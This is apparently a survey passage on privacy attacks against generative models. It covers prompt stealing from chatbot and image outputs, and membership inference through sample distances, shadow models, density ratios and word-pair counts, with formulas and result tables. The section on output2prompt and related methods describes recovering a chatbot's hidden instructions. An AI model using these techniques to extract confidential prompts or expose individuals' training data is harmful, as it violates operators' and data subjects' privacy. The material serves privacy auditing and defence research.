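Users' conversations with a model also contain private information, even when the task seems harmless. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) examined a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT. Personal information appeared in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the code-editing requests, presumably because people paste in whole emails and files. An attacker who has such conversations can read private facts directly instead of inferring them from the model's behaviour.

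The model provider sees only the relay's accounts, or the customer who sent the original queries, so it can't block someone who buys the transcripts a month later. The seller may still have records of the buyer.

### What an output reveals about its prompt

Samples often circulate without their prompts. A company may keep its chatbot's instructions secret, and on marketplaces such as PromptBase, artists display generated pictures and charge for the prompt that made them. The output is evidence about the prompt because some prompts make it much more likely than others. If y₁ to yₙ are separate outputs from one hidden prompt, Bayes' rule gives

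P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ P(x) × P(y₁ | x) × … × P(yₙ | x)

Suppose two candidate prompts seem equally plausible at first, and each output is twice as likely under one as under the other. One output then makes the odds 2 to 1, and ten make them 1,024 to 1. More outputs don't help distinguish between prompts that produce the same results, such as "Summarise this briefly" and "Give a short summary of this", so a prompt's meaning is easier to recover than its wording.

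An attacker who has only samples can't calculate these probabilities for the target model, so researchers usually train another model to guess the prompt. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2024) did this for images in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*. They collected about 61,000 Stable Diffusion images and their prompts from the search site Lexica. A typical prompt named a subject, followed by modifiers such as an artist's name or "highly detailed". They found that an attacker needs both the subject and the modifiers to reproduce the look of an image.

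PromptStealer recovers the subject and the style modifiers separately. A captioning model, retrained on the collected pairs, generates the subject from the image. A classifier then tests the image for signs of each modifier on a fixed list, and the program joins the results into a prompt. The attack beat three other methods, including ordinary image captioning, which tends to describe what is in a picture and omit the style words. But the classifier can't identify a modifier that isn't on its list, so an artist who uses an unusual phrase has some protection. The attack also needs many pairs of prompts and images from a similar generator.

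*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduces output2prompt, a method that recovers a language model's prompt using only its answers to normal requests. Earlier attacks needed the model's token probabilities or tried to trick it into repeating its instructions, which a provider can watch for and block. Zhang and colleagues collected 64 outputs for each of many known prompts and trained a second language model to write the prompt from those outputs. The second model processes each output separately before combining them, because comparing every word with every other word across all 64 would take far more memory.

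The recovered prompts were usually close in meaning to the originals, even where the wording differed. The method also worked on outputs from language models that were not used in its training, which matters to an attacker who doesn't know which model produced the samples. To recover a chatbot's hidden instructions, Zhang and colleagues asked it questions that any customer might ask. A passive attacker would instead have to find dozens of outputs from the same hidden prompt. That is realistic for a company's chatbot, which answers every customer under the same instructions, but not for a private question asked once.

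Later methods need fewer outputs. In *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024), Li and Klabjan used only five and trained no new model. They had an existing language model propose prompts that might explain the outputs, ran these candidates, and repeatedly revised the ones whose results came closest to the originals. In *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2024), Sha and Zhang worked from individual answers. Their program first classifies the prompt, for example by whether it gave the model a role to play or included worked examples, and then reconstructs the text. An attacker can refine a guess from either method by testing it on the target model, though this requires queries.

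An attacker who also sees token probabilities can recover a prompt's exact wording much more often. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used the probabilities from several steps of an answer, which raised the share of prompts recovered word for word from 17% to 60% on one test set. A provider that withholds probabilities therefore protects a prompt's wording somewhat, but protects its meaning much less.

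## Testing membership by distance from the samples

An attacker who has only a generative model's samples can test whether a photograph or record was in the training data by measuring how close the samples are to it. The item is more likely to be a member if one sample is very close or many are fairly close. This attack needs only a way to measure how different two items are, whereas other attacks train a classifier or density model on the samples. The attacker can work from a downloaded file of samples and doesn't have to know what kind of model made them.

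### The nearest sample

Chen and colleagues start from the probability that the generator produces an item x. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a GAN, so they estimate it from n samples, s₁ to sₙ:

P(x) ≈ (1/n) × [exp(−d(x, s₁)) + … + exp(−d(x, sₙ))]

Here d is the distance between two items. The exponential shrinks so quickly that distant samples hardly matter. If three samples lie at distances 2, 5 and 6, the nearest one contributes about 94% of the total. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the nearest sample, and found that including more made almost no difference. The attack has three steps:

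1. Collect n samples from the target model.
2. Find the distance from x to the nearest one, R(x) = min d(x, sᵢ).
3. Label x a member if R(x) is below a threshold.

R(x) is called the reconstruction distance because the nearest sample is taken as the model's closest reproduction of x. Reporting AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a real attacker has to choose one without knowing which items are members.

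### Counting samples within a radius

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, count nearby samples instead. Their score is the share of samples that fall within a radius ε of the item:

f(x) = (number of samples with d(x, sᵢ) ≤ ε) / n

If 12 of 100,000 samples lie within the radius, the score is 0.00012. A higher score means x is more likely to be a member. A single sample that lands close to x by luck affects this score less than it affects the reconstruction distance, as long as other items have several samples nearby.

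The result depends heavily on ε. If ε is too small, every item scores zero, and if it is too large, every sample counts for every item. Hilprecht and colleagues give two rules for choosing it. The median rule sets ε to the median of the distances from each tested item to its nearest sample. If five items have nearest samples at distances 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, then ε is 4. The items at 7 and 9 score zero, and the other three each have at least one sample within the radius. The percentile rule sets ε so that a small, fixed share of the distances between all tested items and all samples falls below it.

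Neither rule requires any known members, which suits an attacker who has only samples. But the median rule gives nearly half the items a score of zero, so the attack can't rank them. The median rule also makes each item's score depend on which other items the attacker is testing.

### Measuring the distance between images

Adding up the squared differences between two images' pixels, the obvious way to compare them, can give a very misleading measure of how similar they are. If a photograph of a striped shirt shifts sideways by the width of one stripe, nearly every pixel on the shirt changes, although a person would call the two pictures the same. Photographs of two different people in front of the same white wall may differ less by this measure than two photographs of one person in different rooms.

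Hilprecht and colleagues tried three measures that ignore some of these differences. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the main ways in which a set of images varies and describes each image by a few dozen or a few hundred numbers. The second summarises the directions of the edges in each part of the picture, and the third compares how much of each colour the pictures contain, wherever it appears. Each measure discards some information, so it can miss differences between unrelated images, such as two beach scenes with almost the same colours.

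Chen and colleagues used squared pixel differences when they had only samples. When they also had the model's parameters, they added a measure based on the features that a neural network detects in images, but it raised the AUC by at most 0.01. Their face photographs were already aligned so that eyes and mouths fell in the same places, which probably explains why comparing pixels worked about as well. Pixel comparison may work less well on photographs that are not aligned.

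### Calibration with a reference model

Some items are close to the samples of almost any model. A plain face against a plain background is easy to match, whereas a face half hidden by a hat and a hand is hard to match even for a model trained on that very picture. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues train a reference model on similar but separate data and subtract its distance:

R_cal(x) = (distance to the nearest target sample) − (distance to the nearest reference sample)

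The lower the result, the more likely x is to be a member. Suppose an attacker has two items:

| Item | Nearest target sample | Nearest reference sample | Calibrated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

Judging by raw distance, we would guess that A was in the training data, because 2.0 is less than 3.0. Calibrating the distance changes the guess to B, which is the better guess. A reference model that wasn't trained on A gets almost as close to it as the target does, so the target's closeness is little evidence that it was trained on A. B is an unusual item that the reference model can't get near, and the target comes much closer, which training on B would explain.

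Chen and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the probability of membership is about 1 / (1 + exp(R_cal)) when half the tested items are members. This gives 52% for A and 88% for B. The percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because measuring distance in different units would change them, but B would still rank above A.

Training on B is only one possible explanation. If the target's training data had many people in hats and the reference data had few, the target would come closer to every picture of someone in a hat, whether or not it had trained on that picture. The reference data therefore needs to come from much the same population. To attack models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Chen and colleagues trained their reference model on another public collection of faces.

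An attacker can also calibrate without training a second generator. For tables, Ward and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest real record in a reference set. They also test a calibrated count, which is the ratio of samples to reference records among the points closest to x in the two sets combined. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) calibrates attacks on artificial text with either real reference texts or, if the attacker can run the generating system, artificial texts made from them.

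Ward and colleagues ranked ten attacks from 1 (best) to 10 on each of their artificial tables. Calibration improved the average rank of the nearest-sample attack from 4.9 to 4.6 on AUC, and from 5.0 to 4.2 on the share of members found without any false accusations. The calibrated count had the best average rank on AUC, 3.6, but the worst on the second measure, 6.5. It probably ranked badly there because a count of a few neighbours can take only a few values, so many members and non-members tie for the top score.

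### Results as the training set grows

Chen and colleagues ran their tests on three kinds of data: CelebA face images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels; the hospital records of 41,307 intensive-care patients, each with 1,071 yes-or-no entries; and the locations where 34,336 Instagram users checked in around New York. They trained several GAN designs on subsets of different sizes and normally gave the attacker 20,000 samples. The table shows the attack's AUC when it used only samples, for PGGAN, an image generator, and WGAN-GP, a general design they used on all three kinds of data.

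| Training items | Faces (PGGAN) | Patients (WGAN-GP) | Patients, calibrated | Check-ins (WGAN-GP) | Check-ins, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 8,192 | – | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | – | – | – | – |

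The attack weakens as the training set grows because each item has less influence on the model, so the samples fall farther from members. Non-members are also more likely to resemble something in a large training set, which brings the samples closer to them. Calibration helps most at intermediate training set sizes. With 2,048 users' check-ins, it turns a nearly useless attack into a fairly good one.

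The type of model matters as well. The attack on MedGAN, a model designed for medical records, reached an AUC of only 0.54 when MedGAN was trained on 512 patients, or 0.58 with calibration. Across Ward and colleagues' 48 datasets, small training sets also leaked more, but the correlation between size and the best attack's AUC was only −0.24, so size is a rough guide to how much a particular release will leak.

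Attacks are much more accurate when the attacker has more access to the model. Chen and colleagues compared calibrated attacks on models trained on 20,000 faces. Against PGGAN, the AUC was 0.54 from samples alone, 0.58 when the attacker could choose latent codes and 0.68 with the model's parameters. Against a VAE, the three figures were 0.54, 0.73 and 0.94. With either kind of extra access, the attacker can search for a close match instead of relying on one appearing among the samples. Publishing a VAE may therefore be very unsafe even if publishing its samples seems safe.

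Hilprecht and colleagues attacked GANs and VAEs trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, and reported better results than earlier work. They also designed an attack on VAEs that measures how accurately the model rebuilds an item, but this attack needs access to the whole model. When Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on a VAE trained on faces, the counting attack scored 0.51 and the rebuilding attack scored 0.90.

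On the four other models trained on 20,000 faces, the count scored between 0.50 and 0.52, against 0.51 to 0.54 for Chen and colleagues' calibrated nearest-sample attack. Part of that lead came from calibration, and neither attack would be much use against one person. Scores this close to 0.5 can also be due to chance. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a distance attack on artificial records that scored 0.55 on one random split of the test data but averaged 0.49 over twenty splits.

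### Testing a group of items

Sometimes the attacker knows that a group of items is either all in the training data or all absent from it. For example, a patient may have contributed all of her scans or none, and a company may have used all of a photographer's archive or none of it. Hilprecht and colleagues call the task of determining which is true set membership inference, and they tested it on sets of 100 items. They suggest that a regulator could use it to check whether a company trained on a certain dataset.

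Pooling helps because luck tends to cancel out. Some members score badly and some non-members score well, but in the average of m scores this random variation shrinks by a factor of √m, while the gap between members and non-members stays the same. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and are independent, then

AUC for the group = Φ(√m × z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and z is chosen so that Φ(z) equals the AUC for one item. An AUC of 0.52 gives z = 0.05. A group of 100 items then has an AUC of Φ(0.5), or 0.69, and a group of 1,000 has an AUC of 0.94. An attack that is almost worthless against one photograph could therefore expose the use of a whole archive. The gain is smaller if the items resemble each other, because their errors are then similar too. Twenty photographs from one party are worth much less than twenty from different years.

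Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Performing Co-Membership Attacks Against Deep Generative Models*, tested groups of items for membership with a stronger attack that uses the generator's parameters. They trained a small neural network to find latent codes that make the generator reproduce the items, then scored each group by its average reproduction error. Against a GAN trained on 1,000 chest X-rays from 100 patients, the attack reached an AUC of 0.85 for single scans and 0.96 for groups of eight. Against a GAN trained on 12,500 celebrity photographs, the AUC rose from 0.53 for one photograph to 0.71 for 16 of the same person.

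The largest increase was on a GAN trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, where the AUC rose from 0.45 for single images to 0.92 for groups of 64. Averaging alone can't explain this, because pooling the scores of an attack that does worse than chance on single images makes it worse still. Training one network on the whole group may have picked up something that separate attacks missed. But the test used only about eight groups of members and eight of non-members, so the 0.92 is a rough estimate.

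Liu and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 1,000 training images for each item in the group to resist the attack, or 64,000 for a group of 64. That estimate is based on the handwritten digits and an attacker who has the model's parameters. They also ran the nearest-sample attack for comparison, and it scored between 0.48 and 0.57 on all three kinds of data. They ran it only on single images, so they didn't measure how much grouping would help an attacker who has only samples.

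### Where distance misleads

Simple items cause false accusations, and calibration only partly solves the problem. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that when records cluster together, artificial records will be close to real ones even if no single real record had a noticeable effect on them. Calibration stops the attacker from accusing everyone in the cluster, but it can't show who was in the training data, because when the target and reference samples are both very close to an item, their distances to it can differ only slightly.

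In high dimensions, distances become too similar to be informative. If an item consists of D independent, normally distributed numbers, the squared distances between random items typically vary by a fraction √(2/D) of their average. That is 100% for two numbers but only 1.3% for 12,288, the number in a 64-by-64 colour picture. Distances between real pictures vary more than this because neighbouring pixels tend to match, and reducing the pictures with PCA helps further. Counting the samples within a radius ε is also sensitive to the choice of ε. In ten dimensions, halving the radius cuts the volume inside it by a factor of 1,024, so a small mistake in ε can leave nearly every item with no samples or with far too many.

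A distance over many columns can also hide a leak in one of them. Suppose a program makes artificial records by filling in each column separately, based on how often each value appears in the training data. If the only person aged 103 in the city is in that data, some artificial records will have the age 103, which reveals her presence. But their other columns are filled in at random, so any or all of these records may not be close to hers.

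Companies often use distance to decide whether artificial data is safe to publish. In a common test, a dataset passes if its records are no closer to the training data than a set of held-out real records is. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, generated more than 10,000 datasets with three older types of generator, including one that fills in columns separately, and most passed. They then attacked unusual records in the datasets that passed, and the AUC was above 0.8 for some of them. Their attacker could train 1,000 imitations of the generator, so it was much better equipped than someone with a downloaded file. Even so, passing a distance test is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

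An attacker with too few samples may have none near the item, even if the model can generate some. Collecting more samples improves the attack slowly. In Chen and colleagues' attack on PGGAN trained on 20,000 faces, the calibrated AUC was 0.51 with 64 samples, 0.54 with 20,000 and 0.55 with 100,000. The distance to the nearest sample shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of samples and D is the number of independent ways in which the items vary. If faces varied in 20 ways, collecting a hundred times as many samples would bring the nearest one only about 21% closer.

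## Testing membership by training a second model

The distance attacks use a fixed rule to measure how close two items are. An attacker can instead train a second model on the samples to learn what is distinctive about them, which may reveal traces of the training data that a simple distance misses. Most attacks that train a second model need something besides samples, such as similar real data or the target's training algorithm.

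### Ranking items with a local discriminator

Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *LOGAN*, published the first membership inference attacks on generative models. Their attacker has a pile of suspected items, knows that n of them were in the training data, and wants to find out which:

1. Collect samples from the target model.
2. Train a GAN on them, as if they were real data.
3. Give every suspected item to this GAN's discriminator.
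4. Rank the items by the discriminator's confidence that they are real, and label the top n as members.

The discriminator learns to accept items that look like the target's samples and to reject the local generator's imitations. If the target overfits, its samples cluster around its training items, so the discriminator should also accept those items with higher confidence. The target can be any kind of generative model, because the attacker uses only its outputs.

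Hayes and colleagues measured the share of the top n that were members. They trained the target on a random tenth of each of two image collections, so guessing would score 10%. Against DCGAN, an early image GAN, the attack scored 40% on photographs of faces and 37% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Against a hybrid of DCGAN and a VAE, it scored 38% on the faces and 20% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who had stolen DCGAN's own discriminator scored 100% on both collections.

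The attack worked best after 50,000 training steps with 32 samples each, or 1.6 million samples in total. Hayes and colleagues estimated that this would take 42 minutes and cost about $2,350 in query fees.

They also tested attackers who already knew whether some of the records were in the training data. The table shows the results against DCGAN, including those for a third dataset, which consists of retina scans.

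| What the attacker has | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Samples and 20% of the training set | almost 60% | no improvement | – |
| Samples and 30% of both members and non-members | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Only the first row is sample-only access. Someone who has 30% of the training set has probably benefited from an earlier leak.

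The 81% is also less impressive because an attacker with labelled examples of members and non-members could score well just by learning to recognise eye disease. The target had trained on all the scans that showed moderate to severe disease, about a fifth of the collection, so the non-members were apparently scans with little or no disease.

### Telling samples from other images

*Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) drops the local generator. The attacker labels up to 5,000 of the model's samples "member" and the same number of real images of similar subjects from elsewhere "non-member". The attacker then trains an ordinary image classifier to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the suspected image. Since the samples imitate the training data, the classifier should learn what the training data looks like.

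The attack seemed to work on very different models:

| Target model | Trained on | Non-members from | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, a diffusion model | CelebA | UTKFace | 0.997 |
| LDM, a diffusion model that takes text prompts | LAION | COCO | 0.929 |
| LIIF, which enlarges pictures | CelebA-HQ | UTKFace | 0.902 |
| VQGAN, a GAN that takes class labels | ImageNet | Open Images | above 0.9 |

The attack also needed few samples. Its AUC was 0.70 with only 100 samples from a DDPM trained on CelebA, and its results stopped improving at about 700 samples across the diffusion models tested.

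But all these tests took members from one collection and non-members from another. CelebA and UTKFace are both collections of faces, but a classifier may be able to distinguish them by cropping or lighting. When Zhang and colleagues took both members and non-members from CelebA, the AUC for DDPM fell from 0.997 to 0.545. The attack can therefore detect the kind of picture a model was trained on, but it can barely show whether a particular picture was included. In a simulation in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), taking non-members from a shifted distribution also made an attack look stronger. Hayes and colleagues had already tried a similar classifier with members and non-members from the same collection, and it did no better than guessing.

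Zhang and colleagues argue that companies training large models use all the data they can get, so there may be no unused images from the same collection. That may be true of some collections. But a photographer who wants to know whether a model was trained on her pictures needs a test that doesn't mistake similar, unseen pictures for training data, and this test probably would.

### Shadow models

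A shadow model is a model the attacker trains to imitate the target's training, with or without a chosen item in the data. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, used shadow models to test whether a certain person's record was behind a published table of artificial records. The attack has five steps:

1. Draw several random datasets from a reference set of real records, each as large as the target's training set.
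2. Train a generator on each with the target's training algorithm, produce artificial datasets from it, and label them "absent".
3. Add the person's record to each of the real datasets, repeat the training, and label the results "present".
4. Reduce each artificial dataset to a list of features, such as the average of each column, how often each value occurs, or the correlations between columns.
5. Train a classifier to predict the label from the features, and apply it to the published table.

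The classifier takes a whole table as input and can test for only one person. To test for someone else, the attacker has to repeat the attack from step 3.

Stadler and colleagues gave the attacker 10,000 reference records and ten shadow models to attack generators trained on 1,000 records from either a census or Texas hospitals. They measured the attacker's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacker had almost no advantage on five people chosen at random. The researchers also chose five people with unusual records, such as very high hospital charges. Against CTGAN, a GAN for tables, the advantage was above 0.7 for three of the five people with unusual records in the hospital data, and above 0.995 for one of those three.

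Unusual records are the most exposed because they change the features most. Suppose a training set has 1,000 hospital bills averaging $20,000. Adding a bill of $25,000 raises the average by about $5, too little to notice in the samples. Adding a bill of $2 million raises it by about $2,000 and sets a new maximum. If the generator reproduces the average or the range of the column, the change shows up in the samples. A diagnosis that only one patient has can also reveal that her record was in the training set, like the age of 103 in the earlier example. Two generators meant to provide differential privacy leaked unusual records in this way because their software read the ranges and categories from the real data.

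It is hard to predict which features will reveal that someone was in the training data. For the simplest generator that Stadler and colleagues tested, switching from simple summary statistics to correlations between columns raised the attacker's highest advantage on the census data from 0.36 to more than 0.68. This happened even though the generator fills in each column separately, which might seem to make correlations useless to an attacker.

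Houssiau and colleagues found features that worked better than any of these in their tests. They pick random sets of columns and count how many artificial records match the person on every column in each set. One count might be the number of records that share her age and occupation, and another the number that share her religion, region and marital status. These counts reflect unusual combinations of ordinary values, which a column's average would not show.

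### Comparing two densities

Reference data can separate overfitting from records that are simply common, as it does for calibrated distances. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, assume that the attacker has a reference set of real records from the same population. Their method, DOMIAS, scores a record x by the ratio

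score(x) = p_G(x) / p_R(x)

where p_G is the density of the samples at x and p_R is the density of the real population there. The attacker trains one density model on the samples and another on the reference set, and divides the first model's estimate by the second's. Records that score above a threshold count as members. One possible threshold is the median score of the tested records, which suits a test where half of them are members.

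Suppose a hospital trains a generator on 1,000 patients, and an attacker measures density by counting the records within a fixed distance of two people:

| Person | Reference records nearby | Samples nearby | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 70 with high blood pressure | 5% | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| B, aged 25 with heart failure | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 |

A has thirteen times as many samples nearby, so an attack that used only the samples would pick A, while one that uses the ratio picks B. We would expect about one patient like B in a training set of 1,000, but the samples suggest four. This excess, called local overfitting, means that either the training set happened to contain several such patients or the generator is producing one of them too often. Both would make it more likely that B was in the training set.

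The ratio also doesn't depend on the units. Replacing incomes with their logarithms changes both densities at a given point by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Distances do change, so a distance attack can give different results depending on how the attacker prepares the data. The calibrated distance in *GAN-Leaks* is a rough version of the same ratio.

van Breugel and colleagues tested DOMIAS on artificial records from a VAE trained on heart-failure patients. Half of the people tested were members. Among the 20% with the highest DOMIAS scores, 86% were members, compared with 75% for the nearest-sample attack, 57% for its calibrated version and 51% for LOGAN without side information. DOMIAS was also better at identifying a small group of patients on a certain blood-pressure drug than patients in general, whereas most of the other attacks made that group look safer than average.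 On CelebA faces, 66% of the top 2% were members, but this figure varied a lot between runs.

As with the distance attacks, the overall results fell almost to chance when the training set was large, though a few people may still be identifiable.

### Newer attacks on artificial tables

DOMIAS measures density at a single point, but a generator may scatter its extra records around a person without putting any exactly where she is. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, designed an attack called Gen-LRA to detect this. The attacker fits a density model to the reference set R, adds the tested record x and fits the model again. The score is the total change in log density at the ten samples nearest to x:

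score(x) = Σ [log p(s | R and x) − log p(s | R)]

where the sum runs over those ten samples s. The score is high if the samples are close to x and reference records are scarce there.

In a simulation where every artificial record was a blurred copy of a training record, Gen-LRA found about 40% of the members without any false accusations, about twice as many as the nearest-sample attack and four times as many as DOMIAS. When the copies were almost exact, the simpler attacks did as well or better. Ward and colleagues also ran nine attacks on 1,525 artificial datasets, and Gen-LRA performed best more than twice as often as any other. But an attacker usually can't check which attack works best on a given table. Ward and Wang (2025) found in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* that no attack was always best, and that combining several was safer than relying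 on one.

In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) compared DOMIAS with a shadow-model attack, which they ran on one typical record and on the most unusual one. They work for Aindo, which makes its own generator. The table shows the AUC of the attacks on four other generators, each trained on 1,000 census records.

| Generator | DOMIAS | Shadow models, typical record | Shadow models, most unusual record |
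|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SynthPop | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ARF | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| CTGAN | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The shadow-model attack did better than DOMIAS partly because it was aimed at the most unusual record. On a typical record, its lead was small or absent. Across all the datasets and generators that Scassola and colleagues tested with both attacks, the DOMIAS scores had almost no correlation (0.12) with the shadow-model scores for the most unusual record. An owner who runs DOMIAS and gets a low average therefore learns little about the risk to the most exposed person.

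The shadow-model attack also needed far more computation and data than DOMIAS. Each attack required training the generator 1,200 times and used 20 to 74 times as much extra data as the training set contained. DOMIAS took less than four seconds and used extra data six times the size of the training set.

These attacks all treat a table as a set of separate records, but a hospital might publish one table of patients and a linked table of their visits. A patient's whole history of visits is probably more distinctive than any single row, but according to *Finding Connections* (2026), nobody has yet shown an attack that successfully uses the links between tables.

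### What the attacker needs besides samples

| Attack | Other data | Knowledge about the target | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGAN | None | Size of the training set | One GAN |
| Zhang and colleagues | Similar images from elsewhere | None | One classifier |
| Shadow models | Real records from the same population | Training algorithm and dataset sizes | 10 to 1,200 generators and a classifier |
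| DOMIAS | Real records from the same population | None | Two density models |
| Gen-LRA | Real records from the same population | None | One density model, plus one for each record tested |

LOGAN comes closest to using samples alone, but that version of the attack did no better than chance on the heart-failure records. DOMIAS and Gen-LRA also need reference data, but they need nothing from the target's owner beyond the samples, so they count as sample-only attacks, though not in the strictest sense.

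Shadow-model attacks differ in that the attacker has to know how the owner trained the generator. Ward and colleagues argue that an owner can easily defeat these attacks by keeping that secret. Secrecy would make them harder, but an attacker could still guess the training method, since many organisations use the same few open-source programs.

Papers don't always make this requirement obvious. *MIA-EPT* (2025) describes its attack as purely black-box because it never queries the target. The attack looks for records whose values are unusually easy to predict from one another, and the attacker trains shadow models with the target's architecture to learn what counts as unusual. MAMA-MIA, another attack on artificial tables, was inspired by DOMIAS, but *TAMIS* (2025) notes that the attacker must know the generation method and all its settings.

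How easily an attacker can get reference data depends on the dataset. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) discusses the "motivated intruder" test used by the UK's data-protection regulator, in which the attacker is a competent person with appropriate resources. Such a person could probably find records similar to those in an ordinary census or housing dataset. Finding them for a rare-disease registry is harder, because the registry may include most of the patients in the country, which leaves few others to use as a reference.

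A small reference set makes the DOMIAS ratio unreliable for unusual people. If one person in a thousand resembles B, a reference set of 1,000 might easily contain none or three. The attacker would then greatly overestimate or underestimate B's ratio.

The reference set should also come from much the same population, as with calibrated distances, but the match needn't be exact. Van Breugel and colleagues imagined a healthcare provider that publishes artificial records of diabetics, and an attacker whose reference set also includes people without diabetes. The attack got worse as the share of non-diabetics rose to 80%, but with a small or moderate mismatch it still did better than attacks without reference data.

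Even rough knowledge of the population helps an attacker. In a test on Californian housing data, van Breugel and colleagues replaced the reference set with just the mean and standard deviation of one column, median income. The attack still beat versions that used only the density of the samples. Many statistics offices publish such figures.

In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guepin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) replaced the real reference records used for shadow models with artificial ones, including in a version where the attacker had only the published table. The attacks still worked on two datasets and two generators, though Scassola and colleagues call the loss of accuracy significant.

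## Membership inference on large text and image models

The membership attacks on image generators did little better than chance once the target had trained on 20,000 faces. Large language and image models train on vastly more data, often using each item only once, so a typical item should affect the model much less. Researchers have still reported high scores for attacks on these models, including GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, but a flaw in the tests could explain many of these scores. There is better evidence of leaks from the smaller, private collections that developers use for further training.

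### Planted records in artificial text

Meeus and colleagues tested an attack that uses only text generated by a language model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass over either 43,296 film review excerpts or 120,000 news articles. They used prompts such as "This is a sentence with a positive sentiment:" to generate as many artificial texts as there were real ones. To see what leaked, they prepared 1,000 test records and planted about half of them in the training data, repeating each planted record 12 times.

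The attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the artificial text. It estimates the probability that word w follows word v as

P(w | v) = (C(v, w) + 1) / (C(v) + V)

where C(v, w) is how often the pair occurs, C(v) is how often v occurs, and V is the number of different words. Adding 1 stops a single unseen pair from making the probability of a whole record zero. The attacker multiplies the probabilities of all the pairs in a test record, does the same using text from four reference models, and divides the target's result by the reference average. A high ratio suggests that the target trained on the record.

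The table compares this attacker with one who can see the model's output probabilities. The invented records came from a language model set to write unusual text.

| Test records | AUC, text only | AUC, probabilities | Members found at 1% false positives, text only | Same, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 0.74 | 0.91 | 10% | 15% |
| Invented reviews | 0.62 | 0.999 | 4% | 97% |
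| Real news | 0.68 | 0.99 | 5% | 94% |
| Invented news | 0.65 | 0.996 | 5% | 96% |

Meeus and colleagues also tried a distance attack, which measured how similar each record was to the 25 closest artificial texts. Its AUC was 0.60 at best, because the model rarely copied long phrases. Small changes in how often words occur together were more revealing. In one experiment, about 30 of the word pairs in a 50-word record appeared in the artificial text if the model had trained on the record, and 28 if it hadn't.

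The text-only attacker needed a record to occur about eight times as often as the attacker who saw probabilities did, and the two did best on different records. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 31 means that predicting each token is, on average, as hard as choosing among 31 equally likely ones. The attacker who saw probabilities did better as a record's perplexity rose. The text-only attacker also improved at first but then fell to chance, because a model that has memorised gibberish is unlikely to produce it when prompted for a film review.

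Meeus and colleagues tried records that start like an ordinary review and end strangely, because the model is more likely to write something like the opening and the odd ending is easier to memorise. When 30 of the 50 words were ordinary, the AUC on reviews was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for wholly invented records of the same perplexity and 0.74 for real ones. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 10% of the real reviews and 7% of the mixed records, so the advantage of the mixed design is small. Since the attack did worse on wholly invented records than on real ones, owners who test a dataset by planting random strings in it could easily conclude that it is safe to publish when it isn't.

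The attacker in these tests knew the training method, the prompts, the sampling settings and all the private data except which test records it contained. An owner checking a dataset before release has all this information, but an outsider with less of it would probably do worse.

### Asking a language model to continue a passage

Attackers who test a commercial language model can usually choose the prompt. An early method, SaMIA, gives the model the first half of a passage and measures how many words its continuations share with the real second half. The continuations soon diverge from the original, even if the model was trained on it. Yi and Li avoid this by having the model predict one word at a time, always from the passage's true preceding words. They also count words with a similar meaning as partial matches.

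Yi and Li then repeat the test with several passages that the model has not trained on placed in front of the prompt. Unfamiliar text of this kind tends to disrupt the model's predictions more for members than for non-members. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* adds a third version of the prompt, with known members in front. It scores a passage by

(L_non-members − L_members) / L_alone

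where each L is the passage's average log probability per word in one of the three versions. Suppose the values are −3.0, −2.4 and −2.5. The score is then −0.6 / −2.5 = 0.24, and a higher score suggests membership. With ten samples per word, a 32-word passage takes nearly a thousand requests.

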